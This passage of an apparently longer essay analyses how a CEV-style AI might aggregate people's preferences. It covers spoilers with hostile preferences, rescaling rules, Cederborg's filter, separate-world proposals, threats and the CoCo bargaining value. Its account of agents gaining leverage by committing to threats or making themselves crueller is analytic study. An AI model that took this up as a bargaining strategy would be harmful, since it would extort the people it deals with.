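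A spoiler does worse than a merely different agent because, like ordinary agents, it has a skewed utility function. It uses most of its scale to record how much it would like everyone else to suffer, which leaves little for its harmless project. At 1% of the population, spoilers win only if r is above about 0.98. They need about 2% of the population if r is 0.5, and about 17% if r is 0.05. A merely different agent needs just under 1%. Hostility is therefore a disadvantage under this rule, but ordinary agents can still lose everything because of their own skew.

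The result is also all or nothing, since the 99 ordinary agents keep the whole future if k is 97 and lose it if k is 99. The Nash solution does not change this abruptly. If people valued the first galaxies more than the later ones, dividing the future might give the highest total, but the skew would still reduce the weight of the ordinary agents' utilities in that total.

When the other agent is merely different, nobody wants universal suffering, yet including it as an option decides the outcome. Without it, the ordinary agents' scale runs from nothing to the good future, which then wins by 99 to 1. Dhillon and Mertens accept this kind of dependence on other options. They argue that we can see how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing both with further options. That seems right about measurement, but it doesn't explain why ordinary agents should lose the good future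 because they dread an outcome that nobody wants.

Dropping every option that isn't on the Pareto frontier would remove universal suffering from the list only if the other agent is merely different rather than hostile. A spoiler with an r of 0.99 would then get everything in a case where a harmless rival would get nothing. This fix would again reward hostility, as the worst-outcome baseline does in Nash bargaining.

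If just one of the 99 ordinary agents lied and scored the rival's project at 0 instead of 0.99, the good future would win. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about such rescalings, notes that any rescaling that is immune to lying either makes one party a dictator or sometimes picks an option when another would be better for everyone. In CEV the AI works out people's wishes itself, so ordinary agents couldn't protect themselves by lying.

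The maximin rule also uses rescaled utilities, but instead of adding them, it picks the option whose lowest score from any agent is highest. The good future gets a 0 from the spoiler, and universal suffering gets a 0 from everyone else. The spoiler's harmless project gets r from the spoiler and 0.99 from the others. If r is 0.05, the project's lowest score is 0.05, so maximin devotes the whole future to a single spoiler's project, however many ordinary agents there are. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximin is as fanatical as the weighted sum, though only a view with very low scores can determine its choice.

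### What counts as an equal say?

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the scale from 0 to 1 was uniquely fair. To show that the choice is arbitrary, he noted that one could just as well set each person's worst option at 0 and make that person's scores add up to 1. This would make a very large difference for spoilers.

Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, 99 of them equally good for ordinary agents and one of universal suffering. An ordinary agent has to spread its single point over the 99 good futures, so each gets 1/99. A pure inverter puts its whole point on universal suffering. One inverter would therefore tie with 99 ordinary agents, and two inverters would beat 98 ordinary agents. The size of k doesn't affect this result.

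Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject Sen's alternative because it treats a utility function and its mirror image unequally. A negatively skewed function with a few terrible options, which they call "Top-Heavy", gets less weight than the same function turned upside down. They also reject the scale from 0 to 1, although it treats the two alike. In their example, Sophie gives 99% of her credence to a utilitarian theory whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. The other 1% goes to a theory that forbids lying and puts nearly all acts into two classes, right and wrong. On a common scale from 0 to 1, one lie is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. Sophie should then refuse to save her family by lying to a murderer at the door, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%. The merely different agent who takes the future from 99 others has the same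 advantage as this second theory, since all its scores are either 0 or 1.

They tentatively prefer to give everyone's utilities the same variance, which measures how widely the values are spread around their average. One of their arguments is geometric. With two options, each person's utilities can be plotted as a point on a graph, and people who don't care which option wins lie on the diagonal. The further a point is from the diagonal, the more influence that person has on the total. The straight-line distance, adjusted for the number of options, is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so giving everyone the same distance gives them the same variance. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules, including the scale from 0 to 1.

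Giving every agent's utility function equal variance does little to help the 99 ordinary agents. If the four outcomes in the table count equally, the ordinary agents' combined gain from the good future over nothing is 2.28 standard deviations, while the merely different agent gains 2.31 from its own project, so it still takes everything. A spoiler with an r of 0.05 gains only about 0.12, so it still loses.

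### Bob, who wants exactly one thing

The serious weakness of equal variance appears when there are very many options. Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who gives the top score to one option and the bottom score to all the others. Bob cares only about which successor AI to build, and he accepts only one exact design.

Suppose there are n options, and Bob assigns utility 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest. His average is 1/n and his standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n, which is close to 1/√n when n is large. To give him the same standard deviation as everybody else, the rule must multiply his utilities by about √n, so his favourite contributes about √n to the sum.

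Other people's scores are much more spread out. An ordinary person would be almost equally happy with a vast number of slightly different good futures, and almost equally horrified by a vast number of bad ones. If half the options are about as good as possible for them and half about as bad as possible, the gap between best and worst is two standard deviations. N such people can lose at most 2N standard deviations between them, so Bob outweighs them all once √n is greater than 2N, or **n > 4N²**. Against 99 people he needs about 39,000 options, and against eight billion about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

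That isn't many when the options are designs for an AI. Cederborg considers designs that give each person's delegate anywhere from zero to 10<sup>20</sup> votes. Varying the votes of just two people produces about 10<sup>40</sup> designs. Bob would win whether his favourite future were harmless or the worst possible one for everyone else, because his power comes from how narrow his wish is.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also consider equalising the average difference between two randomly chosen options, and the average distance from the median option. Cederborg observes that Bob captures these rules too. In fact he does so much sooner:

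| What the rule makes equal for everyone | What Bob's favourite is worth to him | Options Bob needs to outvote eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst | 1 | no number is enough |
| Standard deviation | √n | 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Average difference between two options | n/2 | 32 billion |
| Average distance from the median | n | 16 billion |

Ordinary agents do better under equal variance if terrible options are rare. If one option in a million is terrible and the rest are good, the gap in utility between a good option and a terrible one is about a thousand standard deviations. Bob would then need about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> options to impose a terrible one, which is still far fewer than 10<sup>40</sup>.

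Bob's power can depend on how many times each option is listed, which seems a silly way to count. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares five rescalings, and only the scale from 0 to 1 is unaffected by adding exact copies of an option. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord deal with copies by using the same kind of weights that they use for the Borda rule. If every option has a weight and copies share it, nobody can increase Bob's power by listing the other options twice. But he still gets power from wanting something very specific. If the weights add up to 1, he outvotes N people whenever his favourite has a weight below 1/(4N²), and one exact design among 10<sup>40</sup> would probably have a weight far below that.

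I also find a lone Bob hard to believe in because he has to be almost perfectly indifferent between all the futures he doesn't want, including those in which he is tortured and those in which he is happy. Suppose his favourite future has a utility of 1 and his utilities for the others have a standard deviation of s. After rescaling, his favourite can't be worth more than about 1/s, however many options there are. To outvote eight billion people, he would need s to be below one in 16 billion, and even a very slight preference for avoiding a toothache could push s above that.

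A sect is easier to imagine. If 1% of the population all want exactly the same successor AI, s only has to be below about half a percent. The sect's members could still have ordinary likes and dislikes, as long as these mattered about 200 times less to them than getting that AI. Some religious or political fanatics might fit this description, particularly if extrapolation makes them more consistent.

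### Throwing away the extremes

A standard way to stop a few extreme values from distorting an average is to leave them out. Szabo and colleagues apply this to the weighted sum. For each option, a trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest scores, up to a fixed share of the weight at each end, and averages the rest. With a 10% trim, the firefighting robot ignores the theory that has 1% of its credence, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and goes left.

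A rule that trims 10% at each end is provably safe from fanatical groups of up to 10%, but not from larger ones. Likewise, any other trim below 50% protects only against groups up to the percentage trimmed at each end. The weighted median, which results from trimming as much as possible, is safe from any group smaller than half.

Trimming also reverses the result on the scale from 0 to 1. With 99 ordinary agents, one merely different agent and a 10% trim, the 80 remaining scores are all 1 for the good future and 0.99 for the rival's project. The same trim would remove Bob's enormous score for his favourite option and the scores of a sect with 1% of the population.

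But the lowest scores may come from people in real danger. Suppose 95 people out of a hundred have the faint wish described earlier, and the AI could hurt the remaining five as much as possible. The 95 score the cruel future 1 and the peaceful one 0.999, while the five score them −100 and 1. A plain sum gives −405 for the cruel future and 99.9 for the peaceful one. A 10% trim removes all five victims' scores for the cruel future, along with some of the majority's, and the cruel future then wins by 80 to 79.92.

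With the median, a group of victims as large as 49% can have no effect. In the united-majority example, the median score is 1 for the cruel future and 0.999 for the peaceful one, so the median gives the same result as a head-to-head vote. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once a single view has more than half the weight, the other views don't affect the median, however much their holders have at stake. They suggest a moderate trim as a compromise.

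Trimming a moderate share of extreme scores changes only the size of the group at risk. A rule that ignores the extreme scores of up to 10% of people does so whether those people are spoilers or victims, because it considers only the size of a score. The economist John Harsanyi, who gave the best-known modern argument for adding up utilities, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences from the sum, which requires looking at what a preference is about.

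## Ignoring hostile preferences, or giving each person a say over them

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards a sadist can't oblige anyone to help him hurt a third person. He concluded that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should carry no weight in the sum. People who have such feelings still belong to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality does not. Under this rule, a spoiler would keep a full say over peaceful uses of the galaxies but lose any say over other people's misery. Its value for universal suffering would drop from 1 to 0, and it would count in the sum as a merely different agent, because only its harmless value, r, would remain.

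The usual objection to excluding hostile preferences is that the sum was attractive because it took people's preferences as they are. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian who disagreed with Harsanyi on this point, imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is a sadist who wrongly believes that other people exist and are in torment. Smart thought it better for the sadist to be happy than miserable, since nobody gets hurt, whereas Harsanyi's exclusion would ignore the sadist's pleasure.

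*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. Harsanyi needs a moral premise from outside the theory, and people will disagree about which preferences it excludes. A tenant who resents his landlord's tenth house may be envious, or may think the distribution of houses unjust. Harsanyi would ignore the envy, but presumably not the complaint about justice.

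### Preferences about other people's shares

Ronald Dworkin drew a different line in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), between personal and external preferences. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good, and an external preference is for how goods and opportunities go to others. In one example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Say that 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 will use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes or consider the theatre immoral. The pool wins 60 to 50 if all these preferences count, but loses 50 to 40 if only the personal ones do. Dworkin called the first result a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits both from their own preference and from someone else's wish that they get what they want.

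H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody is counted twice. Each of the 20 has one preference, he argued, and ignoring it treats them as less than equal. Dworkin's rule also excludes many kind preferences, because a parent's wish for their child to flourish and a stranger's wish for prisoners to have enough to eat are both external. Harsanyi nevertheless moved towards Dworkin's position later in life and excluded benevolent preferences as well as hostile ones.

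In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of filter. An output filter, such as a bill of rights, lets every preference into the calculation but forbids certain results. An input filter removes some preferences before the calculation begins. Goodin defended input filters partly by arguing that people have their own reasons to accept them. Most of us have several sets of preferences that conflict, and would be ashamed to put some of them forward in public, so a filter that removes those enforces a judgement we already make.

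This fits Yudkowsky's Fred, who on reflection would disown his wish to murder Steve, but not Cederborg's fanatics, who are proud of wanting heretics punished. In their case, the filter is simply censorship by other people.

### Sen's paradox

If filtering the inputs is so contentious, one might prefer to count everything and protect people with rights. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that even very modest rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Mr A, who is a prude, or Mr B, who is not, or nobody will read it. They rank the outcomes as follows:

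| | Mr A | Mr B |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | A reads it |
| Middle | A reads it | B reads it |
| Worst | B reads it | Nobody reads it |

A would rather read the book himself than expose the impressionable B to it. B would enjoy reading the book, but would even more enjoy the thought of A reading it.

Suppose each man has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. A would rather nobody read it, so "nobody" ranks above "A reads it". B would rather read it, so "B reads it" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "A reads it" to "B reads it", so a rule that respects unanimous preferences must rank A's reading above B's. Every outcome now ranks below another, and choosing any of them overrides either one man's right or a preference both men share.

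Mr B's amusement at A's discomfort is at most mischievous, and the paradox would arise without it. B could rank the three outcomes the same way if he sincerely thought the novel would do A good. It's enough that each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. Sen later suggested that someone who respects other people's rights might not want all of their own preferences to count, which is a voluntary version of Goodin's input filter.

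### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg's proposal is also an input filter, but the person a preference is about has some say in whether it counts. Under the rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the AI ignores any preference about Steve unless it is a form of concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. Everyone whose wishes the AI consults gets the same protection. The rule keeps the parent's love, which Dworkin would leave out, and it lets Steve allow other people's wishes about him that are neither kind nor hostile, such as a rival's wish to beat him at chess.

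In the lottery parliament, the rule removes all of the spoilers' extra leverage. Their delegates can no longer vote for universal suffering, because the AI ignores that wish. The worst outcome an ordinary agent faces is that the spoilers use everything for their harmless projects, so the most it would concede falls from p(1 + k) to p, the same as it would concede to an agent whose preferences are merely different. The spoilers can now expect only a chance p of their harmless projects, so they will accept a share p. With Yudkowsky's figures, the most they can extract drops from the whole future to 1%. A pure inverter has no admissible wishes left, so it has nothing to bargain with and can no longer keep the universe empty by refusing every offer.

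The rule also deals with the case where a hostile majority would win a head-to-head vote for the cruel future over the peaceful one. Once the AI ignores the 51%'s faint wish to see the others hurt, they have no preference between the two futures that counts, so the other 49% decide the vote.

The rule works less well on Sen's paradox, because it resolves only some versions. If B wants A to read the book just to see him squirm, that wish doesn't count, because it isn't concern for A and A wouldn't approve of it. B's remaining preference is to read the book himself, so the two men no longer agree that A should read it instead, and the cycle disappears. But if B thinks the book would do A good, his wish counts as concern for A's well-being. A's wish to protect B counts for the same reason, and the paradox returns.

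Cederborg argues that his rule can't produce contradictions, because it gives people influence over which preferences the AI adopts and doesn't guarantee any outcome. That is correct, but it also means the rule doesn't guarantee A's right to leave the book unread. If billions of well-meaning people want A to read improving novels, the AI will count all of their preferences, so the rule protects Steve much better from malice than from other people's ideas of what is good for him.

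Cederborg's rule also does nothing about Yudkowsky's wider class of spoilants, who want things that happen to be terrible for everybody else. For example, someone who wants to grind the Earth into material for a sculpture has a preference about the sculpture, not about other people, so the rule does not cover it. Cederborg calls the kind of influence his rule provides necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

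### Criminals, reformers and new minds

Most people want burglars punished, and burglars mostly object. The rule still lets the AI stop burglaries, because a householder's wish to be safe is about the householder, even if satisfying it means locking someone up. It excludes the wish that a burglar should suffer because he deserves to. If better locks would protect people equally well, no admissible preference would favour prison.

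Many people would welcome that, but retributivists think justice requires punishment even when it prevents nothing, and the rule decides the dispute against them before any bargaining begins. It also treats offenders oddly. A remorseful burglar who believes he ought to be punished can approve of his victim's wish for it, so the AI would take that wish into account, but an unrepentant burglar can make the AI ignore it by withholding his approval.

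Cederborg's two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, are another hard case, though he uses them to argue against the parliament and doesn't apply his rule to them. Todd wants animals not to suffer. That wish isn't about Steve, so it counts, and Steve may have to give up bacon if the AI can't make meat without killing pigs. If Todd also wants Steve himself to stop eating meat, Steve can exclude that wish. Steve can also exclude Jeff's wish that people who keep eating meat be punished. Jeff couldn't get around the rule by talking like Todd, because the AI uses what Jeff would want after reflection rather than what he says.

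He might get round it sincerely, however. Suppose Jeff believes that moral purity is the greatest good anyone can have and that punishment purifies people, so he wants Steve punished for Steve's own sake, as an inquisitor might burn a heretic to save his soul. Whether this is concern for Steve's well-being depends on whose idea of well-being the AI uses. If it uses Jeff's, a spoiler can have people punished as long as it believes punishment is good for them. If it uses Steve's, it will disregard Jeff's wish, but also much sincere concern for Steve that rests on values he doesn't share, and the first condition will add little to asking for his approval. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of the terms would block the threat to the heretics, which is plausible when the threat comes from open hatred. Jeff's wish is harder to classify because people have long disagreed about what is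 good for a person.

A more serious gap is that the rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults when it starts, not minds created later. It does exclude the tormented minds of Cederborg's original thought experiment, because the fanatics want them only as a way to hurt the heretics. But it doesn't exclude the wish of a sadist who has no interest in Steve and simply wants a trillion new beings to be in pain.

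Ordinary agents would still be appalled by a future full of such beings. If they valued it at −20, sadistic spoilers with 1% of the votes could again extract up to 0.01 × (1 + 20) = 21% of everything for not creating them. The spoilers could demand even more if the other agents cared more about strangers.

Extending the rule to every mind that might ever exist would close this gap only if a created mind's approval were meaningful, but whoever designs a mind can also choose what it approves of.

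### Only changes that nobody objects to

One fix for the lottery parliament keeps everyone's preferences as they are but limits what the delegates may choose. The randomly drawn dictator can pick only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. The fanatics couldn't threaten to hurt heretics, because that would leave the heretics worse off than they are now.

A finite amount of malice needn't block every deal. Suppose a machine can make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic. Each person gains 1 from each cake he gets, but the fanatic also loses 1 for each cake that goes to a heretic. If the fanatic gets 11 cakes and the heretics get one each, each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. Everyone is better off than without a deal, though the fanatic gets more than half the cakes because of his spite.

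Cederborg replies that among billions of people some will refuse any number of cakes. He describes a believer who thinks anything as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics, and who would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. An AI that punishes heretics makes them worse off, and an AI that doesn't makes the believer worse off. One believer and one heretic are therefore enough to rule out every action, however many stars there are to share.

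Changing the starting point to a world where the AI exists but does nothing seems to answer the believer's objection, because the unethical AI already exists in that world. Cederborg responds that another believer might not consider an AI that never acts to be in charge of anything, and would object as soon as it did something.

He also gives an example without hostility. Two admirers of ancient Egypt want to rebuild different temples from the same stones. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than see a powerful AI use them for the other temple or leave them unused. Without the AI, the stones would be lost by accident, so one of the two will veto anything it does. As in Sen's paradox, the problem arises because people care strongly about matters that also concern others.

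The chance that at least one such person remains after extrapolation depends on how rare they are. If each person independently has a one in a billion chance of holding out, the chance of finding none among eight billion is about e<sup>−8</sup>, or 0.03%. If each person's chance is one in a hundred billion, the chance of finding none is about 92%. Cederborg's claim that no Pareto improvement exists is therefore very likely true unless extrapolation changes almost every such mind. The patch prevents a terrible outcome, but the AI would probably do nothing.

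The believer is a problem for Cederborg's own rule too. He wants an ethical AI, which on a narrow reading isn't a preference about Steve. To exclude it, the rule has to cover any preference that can be satisfied only by doing something to Steve. But the rule would then also exclude some wishes it ought to admit, such as Todd's wish to spare the pigs when the only way to spare them is to stop Steve from eating them. What the rule excludes depends mostly on the meaning of "about", which Cederborg hasn't defined.

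### A separate world for each person

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggests giving every person an individual utopia, which an AI advocate would build from that person's extrapolated wishes. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and stop people from using their worlds as weapons. Roko thinks most human conflict comes from living close together, and that separate worlds would turn it into a much easier negotiation over resources.

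Cederborg's objection again involves a believer with a duty to punish heretics. The believer's advocate may create only minds that enthusiastically consent to existing, and may not torture them. So it designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become, who thinks he has a moral obligation to exist and who suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. This breaks neither rule, because OldSteve consents and nobody tortures him. Steve would be horrified, because he regards OldSteve as a version of himself. The advocate can make as many slightly different copies of OldSteve as it has room for.

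Roko answered that the advocate shouldn't know that Steve exists. That would require deleting every memory of him, including every conversation other people had about him, and Cederborg doubts that anyone could reliably extrapolate people's wishes after such damage. The believer would also still want any heretics found. A reader of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* had proposed something similar, along with a right to leave any world one doesn't consent to be in. Cederborg replied that the fanatics' objection is impersonal and applies to any world in which heretics go unpunished, whether or not the fanatics remember one.

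A mathematical version of separate worlds edits each person's utility function before the bargaining. Let x be a person's own experiences, z everyone else's, and y the things nobody experiences. The edited function is

edited u(x, z, y) = the largest value of u(x, z′, y) over all possible z′.

The edited function scores every outcome as though other people's experiences were exactly as this person would like. If Ann gets an extra point when Ben suffers, she now gets that point whatever happens to Ben, so it no longer affects what she bargains for. The parties first bargain with the edited functions, starting from an outcome in which everyone dies. They then bargain again with their real preferences, starting from the result of the first round. Love and friendship count again in this second round, and nobody can end up worse off than after the first.

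This avoids having to decide what a preference is about, but it fails if Ann wants to live through Ben's suffering in every detail. Her own experiences, which the edit doesn't change, would then contain a suffering copy of Ben. The first round can give her that world, and Ben can remove the copy in the second round only if Ann agrees. Forbidding such copies requires a test for when part of one mind amounts to another person. That would be difficult even for present-day humans, and harder if minds could merge and divide.

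Roko also considered letting people stop things they can't bear in another person's world. Anyone could halt a computation there by giving up as many resources as it uses, and the system would destroy both amounts. Cederborg pointed out that a majority with modest needs could use this rule to leave a minority with nothing. If 100 people have one share each, 55 of them can give up 45 shares to destroy the other 45 people's shares. The 55 keep 10 shares between them, which may be all they want.

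### What the excluded lose

Roko replied to this example that a majority willing to spend nearly everything it had on destroying the minority's worlds would use the same resources to stop anyone from setting up a scheme that forbade this. The same objection applies to every filter, because people have little reason to help build an arrangement under which they lose what they most want.

Cederborg answered that Roko was confusing present-day people with the advocates who would represent them later. People today don't coordinate well and don't know what they would want after extrapolation. The majority in his example also cares only mildly about hurting the others. It would hurt them if it had to give up almost nothing to do so, but it wouldn't risk much beforehand to keep the option.

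Cederborg's rule works well for faint wishes, since each member of the united majority that would find cruelty slightly nice loses only 0.001 if the AI ignores that wish. Committed spoilers lose far more. With 1% of the votes, they could expect 0.01 from the lottery parliament even without a deal. Under Cederborg's rule they get 1% of the future for harmless use, which is worth 0.009 to them if r is 0.9 but only 0.0005 if r is 0.05. The cruellest spoilers so have the strongest reason to resist, and pure inverters would lose everything they wanted. If such people are few and have no special power over the project, the others can go ahead without their consent.

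Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards that all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. Taken literally, that gives spoilers a say in the negotiation, and a filter adopted beforehand removes part of that say. The difficulty grows with the number of people the filter affects. Excluding only the wish to torture would antagonise very few people. A broad reading of Cederborg's rule would also exclude retribution, much religious discipline and many people's disapproval of how their neighbours live, which would give a large part of humanity a reason to oppose the AI before anyone had built it.

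## Threats and manufactured hostility

Filters like Cederborg's deal with people who sincerely want others to suffer. An agent with no such wish may still threaten to cause suffering if it expects its victim to give in. Refusing to give in works well against that agent but badly against a spoiler, who wants the suffering anyway.

### A policy of never paying

Suppose someone owns a machine that has a 1% chance of making everyone suffer. Otherwise it does nothing, and ordinary agents still get their good future. The owner loses 0.001 to the effort of running it, and offers to dismantle it in exchange for 5% of the future, which the owner would use for something harmless. The victim is an ordinary agent with a k of 100. The owner is either a threatener, which cares only about resources, or a spoiler with an r of 0.5.

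| What happens | Victim | Threatener | Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim pays | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| The victim refuses and the owner runs the machine | −0.01 | −0.001 | 0.009 |
| The victim refuses and the owner leaves the machine off | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone knows that the victim never gives in, a threatener can only lose by running the machine, so it leaves the machine off. It wouldn't even have built the machine if doing so used any resources. A spoiler gains 0.009 by running the machine, so it does. Refusing is therefore worth 1 to the victim against a threatener but −0.01 against a spoiler, while giving in is worth 0.95 against either. The victim would do best to refuse threateners and give in to spoilers, who would settle for as little as 1.8% of the future.

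That policy requires the victim to know which kind of owner it faces. If the owner is a spoiler with probability q, refusing is worth 1 − 1.01q on average, so giving in is better once q is above about 5%. One real spoiler can therefore make it worth giving in to 19 threateners who pretend to be spoilers. That number rises with the victim's dread of the worst outcome, from one when k is 10 to 199 when k is 1,000.

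### Commitments and acquired tastes

A threatener may be able to make backing down impossible, so it doesn't have to pretend. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel, which forces the other driver to swerve. The owner of the machine could likewise set it to run automatically unless the victim pays. Refusing would then be as bad for the victim as refusing a spoiler. A policy of never paying still helps if the threatener learns of it before setting the machine, so both sides have a reason to commit first.

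In a lottery parliament, commitment removes the difference between spoilers and agents whose values merely differ. A group with different values and 1% of the votes can normally extract only 1% of the future, because it would use its vote for its own project. Suppose nobody in the parliament wants anyone to suffer, but the group's delegates can bind themselves to vote for universal suffering unless they get a concession. The ordinary agents would then concede up to a share p(1 + k) of the future, which is all of it when k is 100.

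An agent could also change what it wants. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) counts changes to an agent's own values as a kind of commitment, alongside handing its decisions to a successor with fixed instructions. Under the Nash solution, such changes could greatly increase the agent's share. With a random-dictator baseline, an agent that has 1% of the weight and whose values merely differ from the others' gets 1% of the future. If it first changes its values so that it cares about its own projects only 5% as much as it wants universal suffering, it gets 21%. If it cares about them only 2% as much, it gets about half.

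All of those resources go to the projects the agent cared about before the change, so it has done extremely well by its old values. But once r falls to 1/(1 + k), or about 0.0099, no harmless deal is possible, and its old projects get nothing. Its best plan is therefore to become as cruel as it can while a harmless deal is still possible.

Any rule that rewards spoilers therefore also gives agents a reason to become spoilers. CEV has some protection against this because the AI works out people's wishes for itself, so bluffing wouldn't help. A man who had taught himself to hate might also disown the hatred on reflection, as Yudkowsky expected of Fred. The designers could also use the values people held before the rule became public. These safeguards would do little about a sect that raised its children to hate outsiders, since the children would have no earlier values to return to.

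### Nash's threats and the CoCo value

In 1950 Nash assumed that neither bargainer could hurt the other without consent, but he dropped that assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953). In the later model, each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and each learns what the other has chosen. Both then state their demands. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. The threats therefore set the disagreement point, and each party chooses its threat to improve the settlement it expects, even if it would hate to end up at that point.

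The mathematics is simplest when the parties can pay each other in money that both value equally. For two-person games of this kind, Kalai and Kalai (2013) proved in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that the main solutions with threats, by Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, all give the same answer, which they call the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), an earlier paper on the same idea, analyzes a game whose payoffs fit two hot-dog sellers, Rosa and Carl, choosing between an airport and a beach. Each seller earns half as much at a location if the other is there too. Each cell gives Rosa's profit, then Carl's.

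| | Carl at the airport | Carl at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Rosa at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The CoCo value splits this game into a cooperative game and a competitive one. In the cooperative game, the sellers maximize their joint profit. They can earn at most 680, with Rosa at the beach and Carl at the airport, and an equal split gives each of them 340. In the competitive game, Rosa tries to maximize half the difference between her profit and Carl's, and Carl tries to minimize it. Depending on where Carl goes, this amount is 40 or 20 if Rosa goes to the airport and 260 or 100 if she goes to the beach, so she picks the beach. Carl then also picks the beach, to keep half the difference down to 100. Adding the results of the two games gives Rosa 340 + 100 = 440 and Carl 340 − 100 = 240. To reach these totals, Carl goes to the airport, earns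 80 there, and receives 160 from Rosa for staying away from the beach.

Carl's threat to compete at the beach is an ordinary business threat. Suppose he could also wreck Rosa's stall, leaving her with −700 wherever she sets up. She would have earned 300 at the beach without a deal, so the wrecking would cost her 1,000. Carl dislikes wrecking things, so he would end up with 80 instead of the 100 he could earn by competing. In the competitive game he now threatens to wreck the stall, and Rosa's half-lead falls from 100 to −390. The CoCo value gives her −50 and Carl 730. They still sell hot dogs at the beach and the airport, but Rosa pays Carl 650, which is more than she earns.

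If h is the harm to the victim and c is the cost to the threatener of carrying it out, both compared with the old fallback, the threat is worth

**(h − c)/2**

to the threatener. Here that is (1,000 − 20)/2 = 490. A spoiler would have a negative c, because it would enjoy doing the damage. If Carl got 20 worth of pleasure out of wrecking the stall, the threat would earn him 510 instead of 490. The CoCo value thus rewards the power to do harm, and it hardly matters whether the person who has that power wants to use it.

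The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* points out that, under the CoCo value, an option is worth $500 to its owner if the owner is indifferent to it but the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid it. This gives everyone a reason to invent increasingly nasty ways of hurting people, purely to improve their position in negotiations.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, study a value for games with any number of players. One of their axioms is that everyone gets the same amount if no group has an effective threat. So shares can be unequal only when some group can threaten the rest, though the threat may be as mild as Rosa's ability to sell at the beach.

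Nash's model also needs something to make the parties carry out their threats. Once talks have failed, wrecking the stall would leave Carl with 80 instead of 100, so he has no reason to do it. Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. A settlement of the whole future might happen only once, in which case a threatener would need some other way to commit itself to its threat.

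### How skew raises the yield of a threat

Since the yield depends on h, negative skew lets a threatener gain much more. If two equally weighted parties are dividing the future, both value resources in proportion to their amount, and neither gets anything without a deal, each takes half. If one party then commits, without any loss to itself, to turning a fraction f of all resources into suffering if the talks fail, the fallback of the other party, an ordinary agent, drops from 0 to −kf. The threatener's share rises to (1 + kf)/2.

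When f is 1%, the threatener's share is 50.5% if k is 1, 54.5% if k is 9, and 100% if k is 100.

If two ordinary agents had the same k and the same weapons, their threats would cancel out and each would again get half, though a breakdown in talks would now be catastrophic for both. An agent that fears nothing worse than an empty future has a large advantage, because it can threaten others with an outcome they value at −100, while they can threaten it only with the loss of its resources.

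People who care about others can also be threatened with harm to those others. In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Even if Bob himself is safe, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether he gives in or refuses.

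### Fallbacks that leave threats out

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* looks for an axiom behind the CoCo value that one could give up, and picks the axiom that extra options can never hurt the player who gets them. The game of Chicken shows why that axiom is doubtful. If your car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone fits a wheel, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, and you do worse.

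It may make sense to concede something to a born spoiler, who is bound to hurt you through no choice of their own or anyone else's. It doesn't follow that you should concede anything to a threatener, who could easily act differently and hopes you won't notice.

The post therefore proposes a disagreement point that both sides would really stick to. Each party's fallback has to be its best reply to the other's, judged only by what happens if the talks fail. The parties then split the gains from a deal equally, as before. Technically the fallback is a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties may coordinate through a shared random signal and neither gains by departing from its part. Applied to Rosa and Carl, it gives the following results:

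| Carl's attitude to wrecking the stall | What wrecking leaves him with | CoCo value (Rosa, Carl) | Equilibrium fallback (Rosa, Carl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has no way to do it | – | 440, 240 | 440, 240 |
| He mildly dislikes it | 80 | −50, 730 | 440, 240 |
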